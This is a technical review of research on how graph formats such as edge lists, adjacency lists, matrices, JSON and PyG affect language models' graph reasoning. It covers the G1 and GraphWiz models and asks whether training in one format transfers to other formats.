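The first possible reason is length. Herbst and colleagues suggest that matrices do badly partly because their length grows with the square of the number of nodes, which adds distracting tokens. Extra length also pushes related items further apart. But length can't be the deciding factor in general, since the most verbose format did best in *PetriBench*.

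The second concerns the model's tokenizer, which may keep one name whole and split another into pieces. Egressy and Stühmer give the example of "Paris" as one token and "Budapest" as two, "Buda" and "pest". To find every edge of a node with a split name, a model has to match a sequence of tokens instead of one. Long numbers and random identifiers can cause the same difficulty, which may be why open models did worse with random identifiers in *GRAIN*. But random identifiers are also unfamiliar, and that study's results can't separate the two explanations.

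The third possible reason is familiarity. Models see a lot of code and JSON in pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, so they may handle graphs better in those styles. Some results fit this explanation. JSON was the best of four syntaxes for Qwen2.5-7B on 24 of the 49 tasks that Herbst and colleagues tested. JSON and NetworkX code were best on average for gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to vary how often each format appears in pretraining and measure the effect.

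### Do models rebuild the graph internally?

If a model turned every encoding into the same internal graph, the format would matter only while the model was reading the input. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SLASH the Sink* that models do something close to this. They wrote graphs as edge lists, grouped the edges by their first node, and recorded the attention weights. Each layer has many attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights. In some heads in the middle layers of Llama-3.1 and Qwen3, the weights formed a sawtooth pattern that matched what the paper calls a "token-level adjacency matrix", which links two tokens if they come from edges with the same first node.

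The pattern was faint because the first token of the prompt took much of the attention. Researchers call this an attention sink, and it also occurs with ordinary text. Liu and colleagues reduced the first token's share and divided the difference among the other tokens in proportion to their existing weights. Without training, average accuracy over nine graph tasks rose from 17.4% to 36.7% for Qwen3-8B and from 28.2% to 35.2% for Llama-3.1-8B.

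The evidence for an internal graph is weaker than this sounds. In the small graph, a path from node 1 to node 4 uses the edges (1, 3) and (3, 4). These share node 3 but have different first nodes, so the token-level matrix doesn't link them. A head could match the matrix perfectly and still miss the connection the path depends on. Grouping also puts edges with the same first node next to each other in the text, so a head that favours nearby tokens would produce a similar pattern. Liu and colleagues also selected heads for how well they matched the matrix, which partly explains a good match among the selected heads.

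The intervention is also inconclusive. When Liu and colleagues changed only the selected heads, Qwen3-8B's accuracy at detecting cycles fell from 39.5% to 14.3%, but it rose to 90.5% when they changed every head in the same layers. They suggest that changing a few heads disrupts how the heads in a layer work together. That may be right, but if the selected heads held the graph and only needed a stronger signal, we would expect changing them alone to raise accuracy.

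Some of the gains may also come from getting the model to give a usable answer at all. On Tox21, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether molecules are toxic, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.3% to 48.5%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the original model probably wasn't answering yes or no in most cases.

Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Mechanisms Perspective*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In models trained to classify nodes, they found that attention between nodes depended more on position in the prompt than on the graph's connections. They also scrambled the connections by swapping a target node's direct neighbours with more distant nodes. Accuracy stayed at about 84% on PubMed, a citation network, and fell from 44.9% to 39.8% on a network of Amazon products. But a model can often classify a paper from the topics of nearby papers without knowing exactly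 which ones are linked, so stable accuracy after scrambling may mean only that the task didn't require the connections.

Attention weights show where a token's information could have come from, but not whether later layers used it. A stronger test changes the model's internal structure and checks whether the answer changes as predicted. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) comes closer to this, though it studies the graph of steps in a model's reasoning, not a graph in the prompt. It found that graph in the model's internal vectors and pushed it towards the correct one, which fixed some wrong answers and left most of the right ones intact. For an input graph, the equivalent would be to delete the edge between nodes 3 and 4 internally and check whether the model's answer changes to "no path" from 1 to 4. Until someone does this, the near-perfect format conversions that Hadifar and colleagues reported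 are better evidence than attention weights that models can read the connections.

### What limited effort can explain

A reasoner with limited effort could always use a correct method and still have a small chance of error on each entry it checked. It would find neighbours and paths more reliably with an adjacency list and count edges more reliably with an edge list. It would struggle with PyG code, and with shuffled edges when the question was about neighbours or paths. These differences in reliability would increase as graphs grew, even though the reasoner understood every graph.

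This reasoner would do equally well if the node names or brackets changed, as long as the order and the amount it had to read stayed the same. It would also do equally well however far apart the shared neighbours were in the *Lost-in-Distance* prompts.

Edge counting allows a rough check of whether extra reading explains the drop in accuracy. If every entry carries the same independent risk of error, doubling the number of entries, as adjacency lists do, squares the accuracy. On sorted edge lists, gpt-oss-20B counted correctly 97% of the time, so it should score about 94% with adjacency lists. It scored 91%, which is within the margin of error for 100 graphs. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same calculation predicts a fall from 78% to 61%, but the model scored only 21%. Extra reading can't account for a drop that large. The model may often have failed to halve its total, for example.

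Shuffling the list is an even clearer test, because counting 33 pairs takes the same number of steps in any order. Shuffling still lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 78% to 43% and gpt-oss-20B's from 97% to 81%. A sorted list may make it easier to track which pairs have been counted, but a reliable counting method shouldn't depend on the order.

The largest model that Herbst and colleagues tested, gpt-oss-120B, behaved more like the imaginary reasoner when only the syntax changed. It averaged 88% with the plain edge list, with JSON and with NetworkX code, and did worse only with PyG, the one syntax that makes neighbours harder to look up.

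## Does training on one format help with others?

Training a model on graph questions raises its scores in the format of the training data. Researchers check whether it also helps with other formats by comparing the scores of the base model and the graph-trained model in a format not used in training. The graph-trained model can do worse in the new format than in the training format and still score well above the base model, so a drop between formats doesn't by itself mean that nothing transferred.

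### One encoding in training, four in testing

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *Can LLM Graph Reasoning Generalize beyond Pattern Memorization?*, using a benchmark called NLGift. They used GPT-3.5-turbo, which the paper calls ChatGPT, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Both models are now very old, but the design is unusually complete because they used every format for both training and testing.

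They encoded graphs in four ways. Two used numbered nodes, one in an edge list and the other in an adjacency list. The third described friendships between named people. The fourth, called "graph expert", told the model it was a graph analyst and wrote edges as letters and arrows, such as A -> E. For each encoding, they fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on 500 questions with worked solutions, then tested it on 500 questions in each of the four encodings. They did this once for connectivity and once for shortest paths. The shortest-path graphs had weighted edges, and the model had to give both a correct path and its correct length.

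Accuracy on connectivity was as follows (in %):

| Model | Trained on | Tested on edge list | Tested on friendships | Tested on letters | Tested on adjacency list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | No graph training | 76.4 | 73.6 | 75.6 | 73.8 |
| ChatGPT | Edge list | 95.8 | 82.6 | 88.0 | 91.2 |
| ChatGPT | Friendships | 89.2 | 95.0 | 89.2 | 89.6 |
| ChatGPT | Letters | 93.0 | 87.4 | 92.2 | 91.6 |
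| ChatGPT | Adjacency list | 80.8 | 78.0 | 77.2 | 96.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | No graph training | 52.2 | 51.6 | 52.2 | 52.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | Edge list | 67.2 | 51.8 | 51.2 | 66.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | Friendships | 50.0 | 69.4 | 68.6 | 54.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | Letters | 48.2 | 54.8 | 62.4 | 48.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | Adjacency list | 66.2 | 51.2 | 50.2 | 72.8 |

Zhang and colleagues tested two models on two tasks, with 12 ways to pair a training format with a different test format, for a total of 48 pairs. They judged each pair by two standards. The lower one, "significant transfer", requires the trained model to beat the base model in the new format by more than chance would plausibly produce (p < 0.01). Of the 48 pairs, 33 met it.

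The higher standard compares the gain with the one that training directly on the tested format would have given. For a model trained on format A and tested on format B, the recovery ratio is

One way to measure how much training on format A helps with format B is to compare the gain on B from training on A with the gain from training on B itself: (score on B after training on A − base score on B) / (score on B after training on B − base score on B).

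A ratio of 0 means training on A did not help with B, and a ratio of 1 means it helped as much as training on B itself. Only 10 of the 48 pairs reached the threshold of 0.8.

For example, ChatGPT scored 0.764 on edge lists without graph training, 0.808 after training on adjacency lists, and 0.958 after training on edge lists. The ratio is therefore

(0.808 − 0.764) / (0.958 − 0.764) = 0.044 / 0.194 ≈ 0.23.

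In the other direction, from edge lists to adjacency lists, the same calculation gives 0.77.

ChatGPT met the lower standard in 21 of its 24 pairs. The three exceptions were all connectivity tests after training on adjacency lists. Averaged over both tasks and the three untrained formats, its recovery ratio was 0.81 after training on edge lists, 0.77 after letters, 0.73 after friendships, and 0.32 after adjacency lists. This may be because a model trained only on adjacency lists gets no practice collecting a node's edges from different places. However, Llama-2-7B's results don't fit this explanation. On connectivity, its ratio was 0.93 from adjacency lists to edge lists and 0.67 in the other direction.

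Some of ChatGPT's shortfall may also come from how it worded its answers. In one example from the paper, the model had been trained on adjacency lists and was then asked whether a path joined A and E in a graph written with letters. It replied "A -> E," which names the right edge but was marked wrong because it wasn't a clear yes or no. A model can evidently find the connection in a new format and still be marked wrong because the format changes how it words its reply.

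Llama-2-7B transferred much less. It met the lower standard in 12 of 24 pairs, and only 3 of those were connectivity tests. In 6 of the 12 connectivity pairs, the trained model scored below the base model, which did little better than guessing. One wrong answer shows that the model failed to read the new encoding. The prompt stated that Evan and Christian were friends, but the model, trained on adjacency lists, replied that a "negative edge" between them meant they were not.

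For connectivity, training Llama-2-7B on either numbered format helped with the other numbered format but not with friendships or letters, while training on friendships helped with letters but not with numbers. Changing how the nodes were named therefore mattered more than changing from an edge list to an adjacency list, much as in PaLM's results on finding a node's degree. The pattern is weaker for shortest paths, where training on either numbered format raised scores in all the other formats.

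The recovery ratio has two weaknesses. It becomes unstable when training on the tested format brings only a small gain, because that gain is the denominator. Llama-2-7B has a ratio of 1.61 from friendships to letters, because training on friendships happened to help with letters more than training on letters did. The ratio also doesn't measure the final score, so a model can recover most of a gain and still be poor at the task. When Llama-2-7B was trained on edge lists and tested on letters, it recovered 81% of the gain on shortest paths but got 15.2% of the questions right.

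Models still handled new formats better than new tasks. When Zhang and colleagues trained models on one task and tested them on another, using adjacency lists for both, 8 of 24 task pairs showed significant transfer and none reached a ratio of 0.8.

### G1 and its claim to transfer

Five hundred questions may be too few to teach a model anything general. The G1 models were trained on 200 times as many, all written as edge lists, and most of their training was reinforcement learning.

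The supervised warm-up that came first was optional, and its purpose follows from how the reinforcement learning works. For each question, the model makes five attempts, and attempt i with reward rᵢ receives the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the five rewards) / (standard deviation of the five rewards).

If one attempt is right and four are wrong, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The right attempt then scores (1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = 2 and each wrong one scores −0.5, so training pushes the model towards the right one. If all five are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The base models failed the hardest tasks nearly every time, so Guo and colleagues first showed them worked solutions. This warm-up raised the 3-billion-parameter model's final average on Erdős from 50.1% to 59.8%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it made little difference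 on easy tasks but raised accuracy on the hardest group from 13.7% to 23.6%.

In the format they trained on, the gains were large. Average accuracy on Erdős rose from 22.7% to 59.8% for the smaller model and from 32.1% to 66.2% for the larger one. Guo and colleagues also claim that training on a single graph description "can even positively transfer to other formats". Their main evidence comes from two outside benchmarks (accuracy in %):

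| Benchmark | Size | Base model | G1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphWiz | 3B | 36.44 | 50.08 |
| GraphWiz | 7B | 44.69 | 57.11 |
| GraphArena | 3B | 14.85 | 24.80 |
| GraphArena | 7B | 28.84 | 41.10 |

These improvements are clear, but they are little evidence that training transfers between formats. The GraphWiz benchmark presents graphs as pairs of numbers, such as (0, 4) (0, 3) (0, 1), which is the format G1 trained on. GraphArena replaces the numbers with people's names, but its sample prompt still lists one pair at a time, as in "Veronica Garcia to Brett Johnson". Neither sample is an adjacency list or a matrix. The benchmarks differ from G1's training data in the source of the graphs, the wording of the questions, some of the tasks and, in GraphArena, the names of the nodes.

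GraphArena provides some evidence of transfer from numbered nodes to named ones, because several of its tasks have close counterparts in Erdős. On its easy problems, the 7-billion-parameter G1 raised accuracy from 84% to 99% for finding common neighbours and from 15% to 63% for finding the diameter. The 48-point gain on diameter can't come from memorizing how numbered edge lists look, because GraphArena's graphs use people's names. But accuracy on another shared task, finding shortest distances, fell from 70% to 62%. We can't calculate a recovery ratio for any of these tasks without a similar model trained in GraphArena's own style.

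Guo and colleagues also tested G1 on the citation networks Cora and PubMed. The prompts give a paper's title and then list nearby papers by their distance from it, a layout that is further from an edge list. The larger G1 scored within one point of its base model on three of the four tests and 3.2 points higher on the fourth, which was link prediction in PubMed. So the training did no harm there, but it helped little. Herbst and colleagues later gave G1 the Erdős questions themselves in several formats and concluded that specialized models excel mostly in the formats they trained on.

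### The GraphWiz models

The same paper reports an apparent failure of transfer. Guo and colleagues tested two models from GraphWiz, an earlier family of graph-trained models that shares its name with the benchmark. One had learned by imitating correct solutions. The other had further training with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. They scored 49.6% and 49.3% on the GraphWiz benchmark, but 7.70% and 10.59% on Erdős and below 1% on GraphArena.

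Guo and colleagues present these results as a failure to generalize to other formats and tasks. The two causes are hard to separate, but the change of format must be the smaller one for Erdős, since both datasets use numbered edge lists. The GraphWiz benchmark has nine tasks, while Erdős has 50, including many that the GraphWiz models were not trained on. Erdős also takes its graphs from real networks instead of generating them at random. The test required answers inside a special box command, so a model that consistently ended its answers differently could lose marks for that alone.

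The comparison also doesn't show whether GraphWiz training helped or hurt on Erdős, because it has no score for the base model, Llama 2, without graph training. If Llama 2 would have scored 5%, then 7.70% is a small gain. The low scores do show that a model can reach about 50% on its own benchmark and do very poorly on another, which is a good reason to distrust scores from a single dataset.

### Reinforcement learning and imitation

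Guo and colleagues attribute G1's better transfer to reinforcement learning (RL). This fits a popular slogan, "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", where SFT is supervised fine-tuning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) traces the slogan to a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues on synthetic tasks, and points out that later comparisons used very different conditions. For example, some used supervised examples without long written reasoning, and others used only brief training.

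Reinforcement learning might preserve more of the base model's abilities, including its ability to read other formats, for two reasons. A model should change less when it learns from its own attempts than when it copies text from another source, and G1's training also included a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

G1's results on the citation networks fit this expectation. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at predicting links in Cora fell from 88.2% to 64.7% after the supervised warm-up, then returned to 88.0% after reinforcement learning. Scores on school mathematics and general exam questions also fell and then recovered. But the warm-up used only a small share of the training questions, whereas reinforcement learning used nearly all of them. Guo and colleagues also trained a supervised model on the larger set, with final answers but no reasoning. It scored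 51.8% on Erdős, but the paper gives no results for it on the citation networks or the other transfer tests.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a more even comparison in *Generalizable LLM Learning of Graph Synthetic Data with Post-training Alignment*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 500 connectivity questions and 500 shortest-path questions, all in one encoding that describes the graph node by node. They used supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or one after the other. For reinforcement learning, they used either a reward based only on the final answer or one that also checked the reasoning for invented edges.

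On new questions of the same kind, reinforcement learning was clearly better. Llama-3.1-8B scored 23.2% before training, 73.8% after supervised fine-tuning, and 81.7% or 93.2% after reinforcement learning, depending on the reward. The transfer tests were eight sets of questions with a hidden graph structure, such as planning how to stack blocks or answering questions that combine several facts. Mean accuracy over the eight, calculated from the scores in the paper, was as follows (in %; ranges cover the two rewards):

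| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 45.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.6 | 40.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 45.6–46.7 | 46.0–46.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 41.9–44.5 | 40.7–43.6 |

The paper reports more favorable results because it averages relative changes. A rise from 11.4% to 22.6% on a hard planning test counts as a 98% gain, which outweighs large losses elsewhere. The largest average improvement it reports is 36.7%, for Llama-3.1-8B after both kinds of training, yet that model's mean accuracy fell from 45.3% to 43.6%. In percentage points, reinforcement learning alone left both models' accuracy roughly unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning lowered it somewhat. This supports the idea that reinforcement learning does less damage, but not that it teaches a general skill. Because the training used a single encoding and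 the tests were different tasks, the results don't settle whether either method transfers between graph formats.

The damage from supervised fine-tuning may also depend on its data. A reinforcement learning run with eight attempts per question trains a model on eight times as much text as supervised fine-tuning with one solution per question. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled for this difference when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on these from 33.8% to 43.8%, and supervised fine-tuning with one solution per question raised it less. Supervised fine-tuning did about as well as reinforcement learning when it used about 138,000 solutions, matching the number of attempts in the reinforcement learning run. About 98,000 of these solutions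 had wrong final answers, but Hou and colleagues suggest that many still contained useful steps.

Supervised fine-tuning worked best, and beat reinforcement learning, when 90% of the solutions in the training mixture came from the model that had already been through reinforcement learning. The best result therefore depended on reinforcement learning having been done first. Even so, the experiment weakens the claim that supervised fine-tuning can only memorize, and it suggests that G1's short warm-up was a poor test of what imitation can do.

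Training on a fixed prompt may also be part of the problem. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) found that supervised models trained on one instruction template kept following it when the instructions changed. Models trained on varied prompts generalized strongly to instructions they hadn't seen. The study varied instructions rather than graph formats, but training only on edge lists is much like training on a fixed template.

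The closest thing to a direct test of reinforcement learning across formats is *SATQuest* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which used satisfiability problems from logic. In these problems, the model must find true-or-false values for variables that make every clause in a list true. *SATQuest* wrote each problem in several equivalent formats. For example, the clause x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃ ("x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true") becomes `1 -2 3 0` in DIMACS, the standard input format for logic software, and a sentence about which cookies would make Alice happy in the story format.

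Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on problems in mathematical notation with three to eight variables. The model improved on problems in that notation, including ones with more variables than any in training. It barely improved on the same kind of problem in story form or in DIMACS. The DIMACS result is more telling because that format has no story to decode and is structurally close to mathematical notation. They report that the trained model produced long but flawed reasoning on DIMACS input and failed to translate it into a form it could work with.

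This result comes from one small model with almost no initial skill at the task, and there was no supervised model for comparison. But it shows that reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee transfer between formats, even when the model has learned something that carries over to larger problems. To settle the question for graphs, a study would need to train one model with reinforcement learning and another with supervised training, using the same edge lists and the same number of solutions, then test both on adjacency lists and matrices. None of the studies above did this. On present evidence, reinforcement learning is probably the safer choice for preserving what the base model could already do, but it hasn't been shown to transfer new skills to new formats better than supervised training does.

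### Which format to train on

In *Asking language models how to represent data for fine-tuning*, Singh, Singha and colleagues looked for a low-compute way to choose which format to train on. They tested three models (Mistral 7B, Phi-3 and CodeLlama) on six tasks, three on graphs and three on writing code from tables or database descriptions. For each task they compared four formats, which for graphs were an edge list, an adjacency list written as a Python dictionary, an adjacency matrix and plain sentences. They measured each base model's accuracy in every format, then fine-tuned a separate copy on each format and tested it in that format.

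In 16 of the 18 combinations of model and task, the format that was best before fine-tuning was also best afterwards, or tied for best. This held for all nine graph combinations and seven of the nine code combinations. If fine-tuning had reshuffled the four formats at random, we would expect only four or five matches. The exact ranking is less certain than the count suggests, because each graph task had only 100 test questions and some formats had nearly the same score.

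Fine-tuning therefore seems to build on a base model's existing strengths instead of replacing them, so a few tests of the base model before training can save many expensive runs. The best format differed between models, and between tasks for the same model. Singh and colleagues also let each base model complete a prompt in any format, but this was a poor substitute for testing. The format the model produced most often gave the best results after fine-tuning in only 4 of the 18 cases, and the worst in 5.

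The choice of format can matter more when the graphs change. *Generalization Boundaries of Fine-Tuned Small Language Models for Graph Structural Inference* (Podstawski, 2026) trained three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters to estimate twelve graph properties, such as diameter and number of triangles. It trained some copies on adjacency lists and others on edge lists, then tested each copy in the format it was trained on. On familiar kinds of graph with 20 to 30 nodes, the two formats gave almost equal results.

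Podstawski then trained models on two families of random graph and tested them on a third. An Erdős–Rényi graph joins pairs of nodes at random. A Barabási–Albert graph grows by attaching new nodes mostly to nodes that already have many neighbours. A Watts–Strogatz graph starts with nodes in a ring, each joined to its nearest neighbours, and then rewires some edges. The table gives the rank correlation and R² for each unseen family, as a range over the three models. Rank correlation is 1 if a model puts the graphs in exactly the right order. R² is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for a model that does no better than always guessing the average.

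| Unseen family | Rank correlation, adjacency list | Rank correlation, edge list | R², adjacency list | R², edge list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi | 0.89–0.91 | 0.86 | 0.65–0.73 | 0.41–0.56 |
| Watts–Strogatz | 0.95 | 0.92–0.93 | 0.47–0.61 | 0.23–0.29 |
| Barabási–Albert | 0.94–0.96 | 0.88–0.91 | 0.70–0.80 | 0.06–0.26 |

With edge lists, the models could still tell which of two unfamiliar graphs had the higher value, but their numerical estimates were much worse. Qwen2.5-3B's R² on Barabási–Albert graphs was 0.70 with adjacency lists and 0.06 with edge lists. The advantage of adjacency lists also grew with the size of the graph, up to 150 nodes, five times the largest in training. This is probably because adjacency lists keep each node's neighbours together, which matters more as the list gets longer. The averages slightly overstate performance with both formats, because every prompt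 stated the number of nodes and edges, and a model can calculate two of the twelve properties (density and average degree) from those alone.

None of these models was tested on a format missing from its training, so the results are evidence about transfer to new graphs, not to new formats. In NLGift, adjacency lists gave ChatGPT its highest scores on both tasks when the test used the same format, but the weakest transfer to the other three formats. For a system that will always receive its graphs in one format, adjacency lists look like a sensible default, subject to a quick test of the base model. If the format may vary, edge lists may be the better training data, though the evidence comes from one old model and 500 questions per task.

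## How much does a graph-trained model lose when the format changes?

A graph-trained model's loss is the gap between its score in the training format and its score in another format. Most of the evidence on these losses comes from Herbst and colleagues. They report that only one earlier study tested how sensitive graph-trained models are to the way a graph is written, and that it covered only edge reordering on a few tasks.

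### Six models and 49 tasks

The experiment covers three pairs of models. The base models are Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters. G1-3B and G1-7B are the same two models after training on edge lists, so a difference between Qwen and G1 of the same size comes from that training. The third pair is gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, which had no dedicated graph training.

The questions come from the test set of Erdős, the dataset built for G1. Herbst and colleagues used 49 of its 50 tasks, with 100 graphs each, leaving out one whose input has a different structure. Each encoding therefore requires 4,900 questions per model, and they repeated each random shuffle with up to ten orders. In total they collected over 1.5 million answers.

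They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero, so that the same prompt always gets the same answer and any change in the answer must come from a change in the prompt. Guo and colleagues had tested at a temperature of 0.06. Moving to zero changed G1-7B's average only from 69.4% to 69.1%, but it shifted the Qwen models' scores on a few tasks by up to 15 points. A gap of that size on one task may therefore mean little, especially for Qwen.

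The training format is a plain edge list, with the edges in breadth-first order from node 1. This order was also one of the most helpful for GPT-3.5-turbo, so the other formats are compared with a fairly strong baseline.

### Lists, matrices and shuffled edges

Sorting the edge list by node number made little difference to any model. The effects of larger changes varied widely. The table gives accuracy (in %) on five of the tasks, with Qwen2.5-7B's score first and G1-7B's second. The shuffled scores are averages over ten random orders.

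| Task | Sorted edge list | Shuffled edge list | Adjacency list | Adjacency matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge counting | 78 → 97 | 43 → 88 | 21 → 25 | 8 → 10 |
| Listing a node's neighbours | 72 → 100 | 52 → 85 | 88 → 99 | 32 → 39 |
| Shortest path | 30 → 74 | 31 → 49 | 35 → 72 | 13 → 22 |
| Breadth-first search | 9 → 99 | 7 → 97 | 7 → 100 | 4 → 34 |
| Maximal independent set | 3 → 90 | 3 → 44 | 7 → 85 | 2 → 13 |

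(An independent set is a group of nodes with no edges between them. It is maximal if no other node could join it.)

G1 loses between 52 and 87 points on each of the five tasks when the graph is given as a matrix. On adjacency lists it loses almost nothing except in edge counting. Across the full set of tasks, Herbst and colleagues also found that matrices often caused sizeable losses, and that the largest drops on adjacency lists were in edge counting and density, which is calculated from the number of edges.

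They also report that the G1 models were the most brittle on average when the edges were shuffled. That is true in percentage points, but G1 held up better than its base model, Qwen, on tasks where Qwen was already fairly good. Qwen lost 35 points in edge counting and 20 in listing neighbours, while G1 lost about 10 and 15. G1's large losses were in tasks such as shortest path (25 points) and maximal independent set (46 points). Qwen had scored only 30% and 3% on those two before shuffling, so it couldn't have lost as many points as G1 did on the second.

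Partial shuffles help explain why edge order affects G1's accuracy. In a sorted edge list, edges with the same first node are next to each other. When the experimenters kept those groups but shuffled the edges inside them, G1-7B still scored 70% on shortest path and 78% on maximal independent set. When they broke up the groups too, it scored 49% and 44%. It scored 70% and 68% on fully shuffled adjacency lists, which still keep each node's neighbours together. So G1 tolerates a lot of reordering as long as related edges stay close together, as we would expect if it can do only limited processing to connect them.

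Breadth-first search is an exception. The training format lists the edges in breadth-first order, but G1 still scored 97% with the edges fully shuffled, so copying the answer from the list can't be the main explanation for its success.

### Two tasks in detail

A loss has two parts. Some of it is a loss that the base model suffers too, because the new format is harder for that task. The rest is a part of the training gain that didn't carry over. If B is the base model's score, G is the graph-trained model's score, t is the training format and f is the new one, then

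G(t) − G(f) = [B(t) − B(f)] + [(G(t) − B(t)) − (G(f) − B(f))].

The first bracket is the base model's own loss, and the second is the shrinkage in the gain.

In edge counting, G1-7B fell from 97% in its training format to 25% on adjacency lists, a loss of 72 points. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 60% to 21%, a loss of 39 points, so slightly more than half of G1's loss has nothing to do with its training. The other 33 points were lost because almost none of what G1 learned about counting edges carried over. Training raised accuracy by 37 points in the training format but by only 4 on adjacency lists, and with 100 graphs, a 4-point gain could easily be chance.

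To count an undirected graph's edges from an adjacency list, a model has to halve the total number of neighbors listed, because each edge appears twice. G1 learned to count pairs very well, but its training never required halving.

The results for breadth-first search were quite different. From sorted edge lists, Qwen, the base model, scored 9% and G1 scored 99%, a gain of 90 points. From adjacency lists, a format G1 had not trained on, they scored 7% and 100%, so G1 kept its whole gain. From matrices, they scored 4% and 34%, which reduced the gain to 30 points. G1 scored 65 points lower on matrices than on sorted edge lists, and the base model's own drop accounts for only 5 of those points.

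The model's method may matter more here than the format's appearance. A model that has learned breadth-first search can use the same steps on an adjacency list, with less searching for neighbours. Counting edges in an adjacency list needs the extra halving step, and a matrix has no node names to look up. These differences would explain all three results, although accuracy scores can't confirm what the model does internally.

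### Listing every edge twice

Herbst and colleagues also kept the edge list but wrote each undirected edge in both directions, so that (1, 2) appears along with (2, 1), and explained this in the prompt. When the list is sorted, this puts all of a node's neighbours together, which should help with some questions. Qwen2.5-3B listed neighbours correctly 39% of the time from the ordinary sorted list and 68% from the doubled one.

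The G1 models again lost the most accuracy, and the largest drops were on tasks that depend on counting edges. With edges grouped by first node, G1-7B's edge-counting accuracy fell from 96% to 17%, slightly below Qwen's 18%. Its accuracy on density fell from 98% to 13%.

Finding a node's degree is the clearest case of training doing harm:

| Model | Training format | Each edge listed twice |
|---|---|---|
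| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 66% |
| G1-7B | 97% | 45% |

G1 went from 19 points ahead of its base model to 21 points behind. The smaller pair shows the same reversal. On the doubled list, Qwen2.5-3B found the degree 58% of the time and G1-3B only 25%.

Herbst and colleagues suggest that doubling makes the text longer and can dilute the useful information. That can't be the main reason here, because G1-7B still listed a node's neighbours correctly 96% of the time from the same kind of list. It more likely counted the pairs containing the node, which gives the degree in the training format but twice the degree in a doubled list. If so, it followed a correct method for edge lists but didn't adjust it to the note in the prompt.

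Something similar may have happened with cycles. G1-7B detected cycles 87% of the time in the training format and 61% in the doubled list, while Qwen stayed close to 50% in both. G1-7B may have treated (1, 2) followed by (2, 1) as a cycle.

Doubling lowered the gpt-oss models' scores less. In edge counting from sorted lists, gpt-oss-20B fell from 97% to 73%, and gpt-oss-120B from 91% to 86%.

### Plain text, JSON, NetworkX and PyG

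The syntax test kept the edges in a list and was meant to change only the surrounding text. G1-7B did best with its own plain format on 28 of the 49 tasks. We would expect about 12 if its scores were unrelated to syntax. Qwen2.5-7B had its best average with JSON, at 34%, compared with about 33% for the plain list.

Herbst and colleagues measure sensitivity to syntax by taking the standard deviation of a model's four scores on each task and averaging it over the tasks. The average was 9.69 points for G1-3B and 10.51 for G1-7B, against 5.98 and 5.86 for the Qwen models of the same sizes. It was 5.41 for gpt-oss-20B and 3.45 for gpt-oss-120B. Taken at face value, graph training increased sensitivity to syntax by 62% in the 3B model and 79% in the 7B model.

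Most of G1's spread comes from PyG, as the paper acknowledges. In edge counting, G1-3B scored 97% with the plain list, 97% with JSON, 98% with NetworkX and 11% with PyG. The standard deviation of those four scores is 37 points, but it falls to less than half a point without PyG.

PyG is a poor test of syntax because it changes three things at once: it presents the graph as code, lists every edge twice and separates each edge's endpoints. The plain-text prompt that lists edges twice includes a note saying so, but the PyG prompt doesn't, so the model has to rely on the library's conventions.

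The plain doubled lists partly separate these three changes. The scores below are percentages for G1-3B, with the doubled list fully shuffled.

| Task | Plain edge list | Plain list, each edge twice | PyG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge counting | 97 | 12 | 11 |
| Listing a node's neighbours | 94 | 78 | 40 |

In edge counting, doubling the edges in ordinary text lowers the score as much as PyG does, so there is no sign that the code itself makes things worse. In listing neighbours, doubling and shuffling together explain only 16 of the 54 points lost. Most of the rest probably comes from separating each edge's endpoints. G1-3B scored 94% on listing neighbours with NetworkX, so it had no trouble with code as such.

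JSON and NetworkX are the real changes of syntax, and G1-3B loses at most 7 points on them in these two tasks. It loses much more when the edges are arranged differently. The difference between G1's spread of 10.51 and Qwen's 5.86 therefore reflects computational structure more than syntax.

### Scores that have room to fall

Even a fair set of formats would not make G1 and Qwen directly comparable, because a low-scoring model has less to lose. One rough correction is to divide each spread by the model's average accuracy in the plain format. (The averages leave out two of the 49 tasks, for which Guo and colleagues had reported no results.)

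| Model | Average accuracy | Spread across syntaxes | Spread divided by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.3% | 5.98 | 0.25 |
| G1-3B | 62.5% | 9.69 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.0% | 5.86 | 0.17 |
| G1-7B | 69.1% | 10.51 | 0.15 |

By this measure, the G1 models are slightly less sensitive to format than their base models. The correction is imperfect, because random variation widens every spread and has a larger effect when accuracy is low. It also hides tasks on which G1 is more fragile, such as computing the clustering coefficient, which measures how many of a node's neighbours are joined to each other. On that task, moving from plain text to PyG cut G1-7B's accuracy from 88% to 48%, a relative loss of 45%, and Qwen's from 50% to 38%, a relative loss of 24%.

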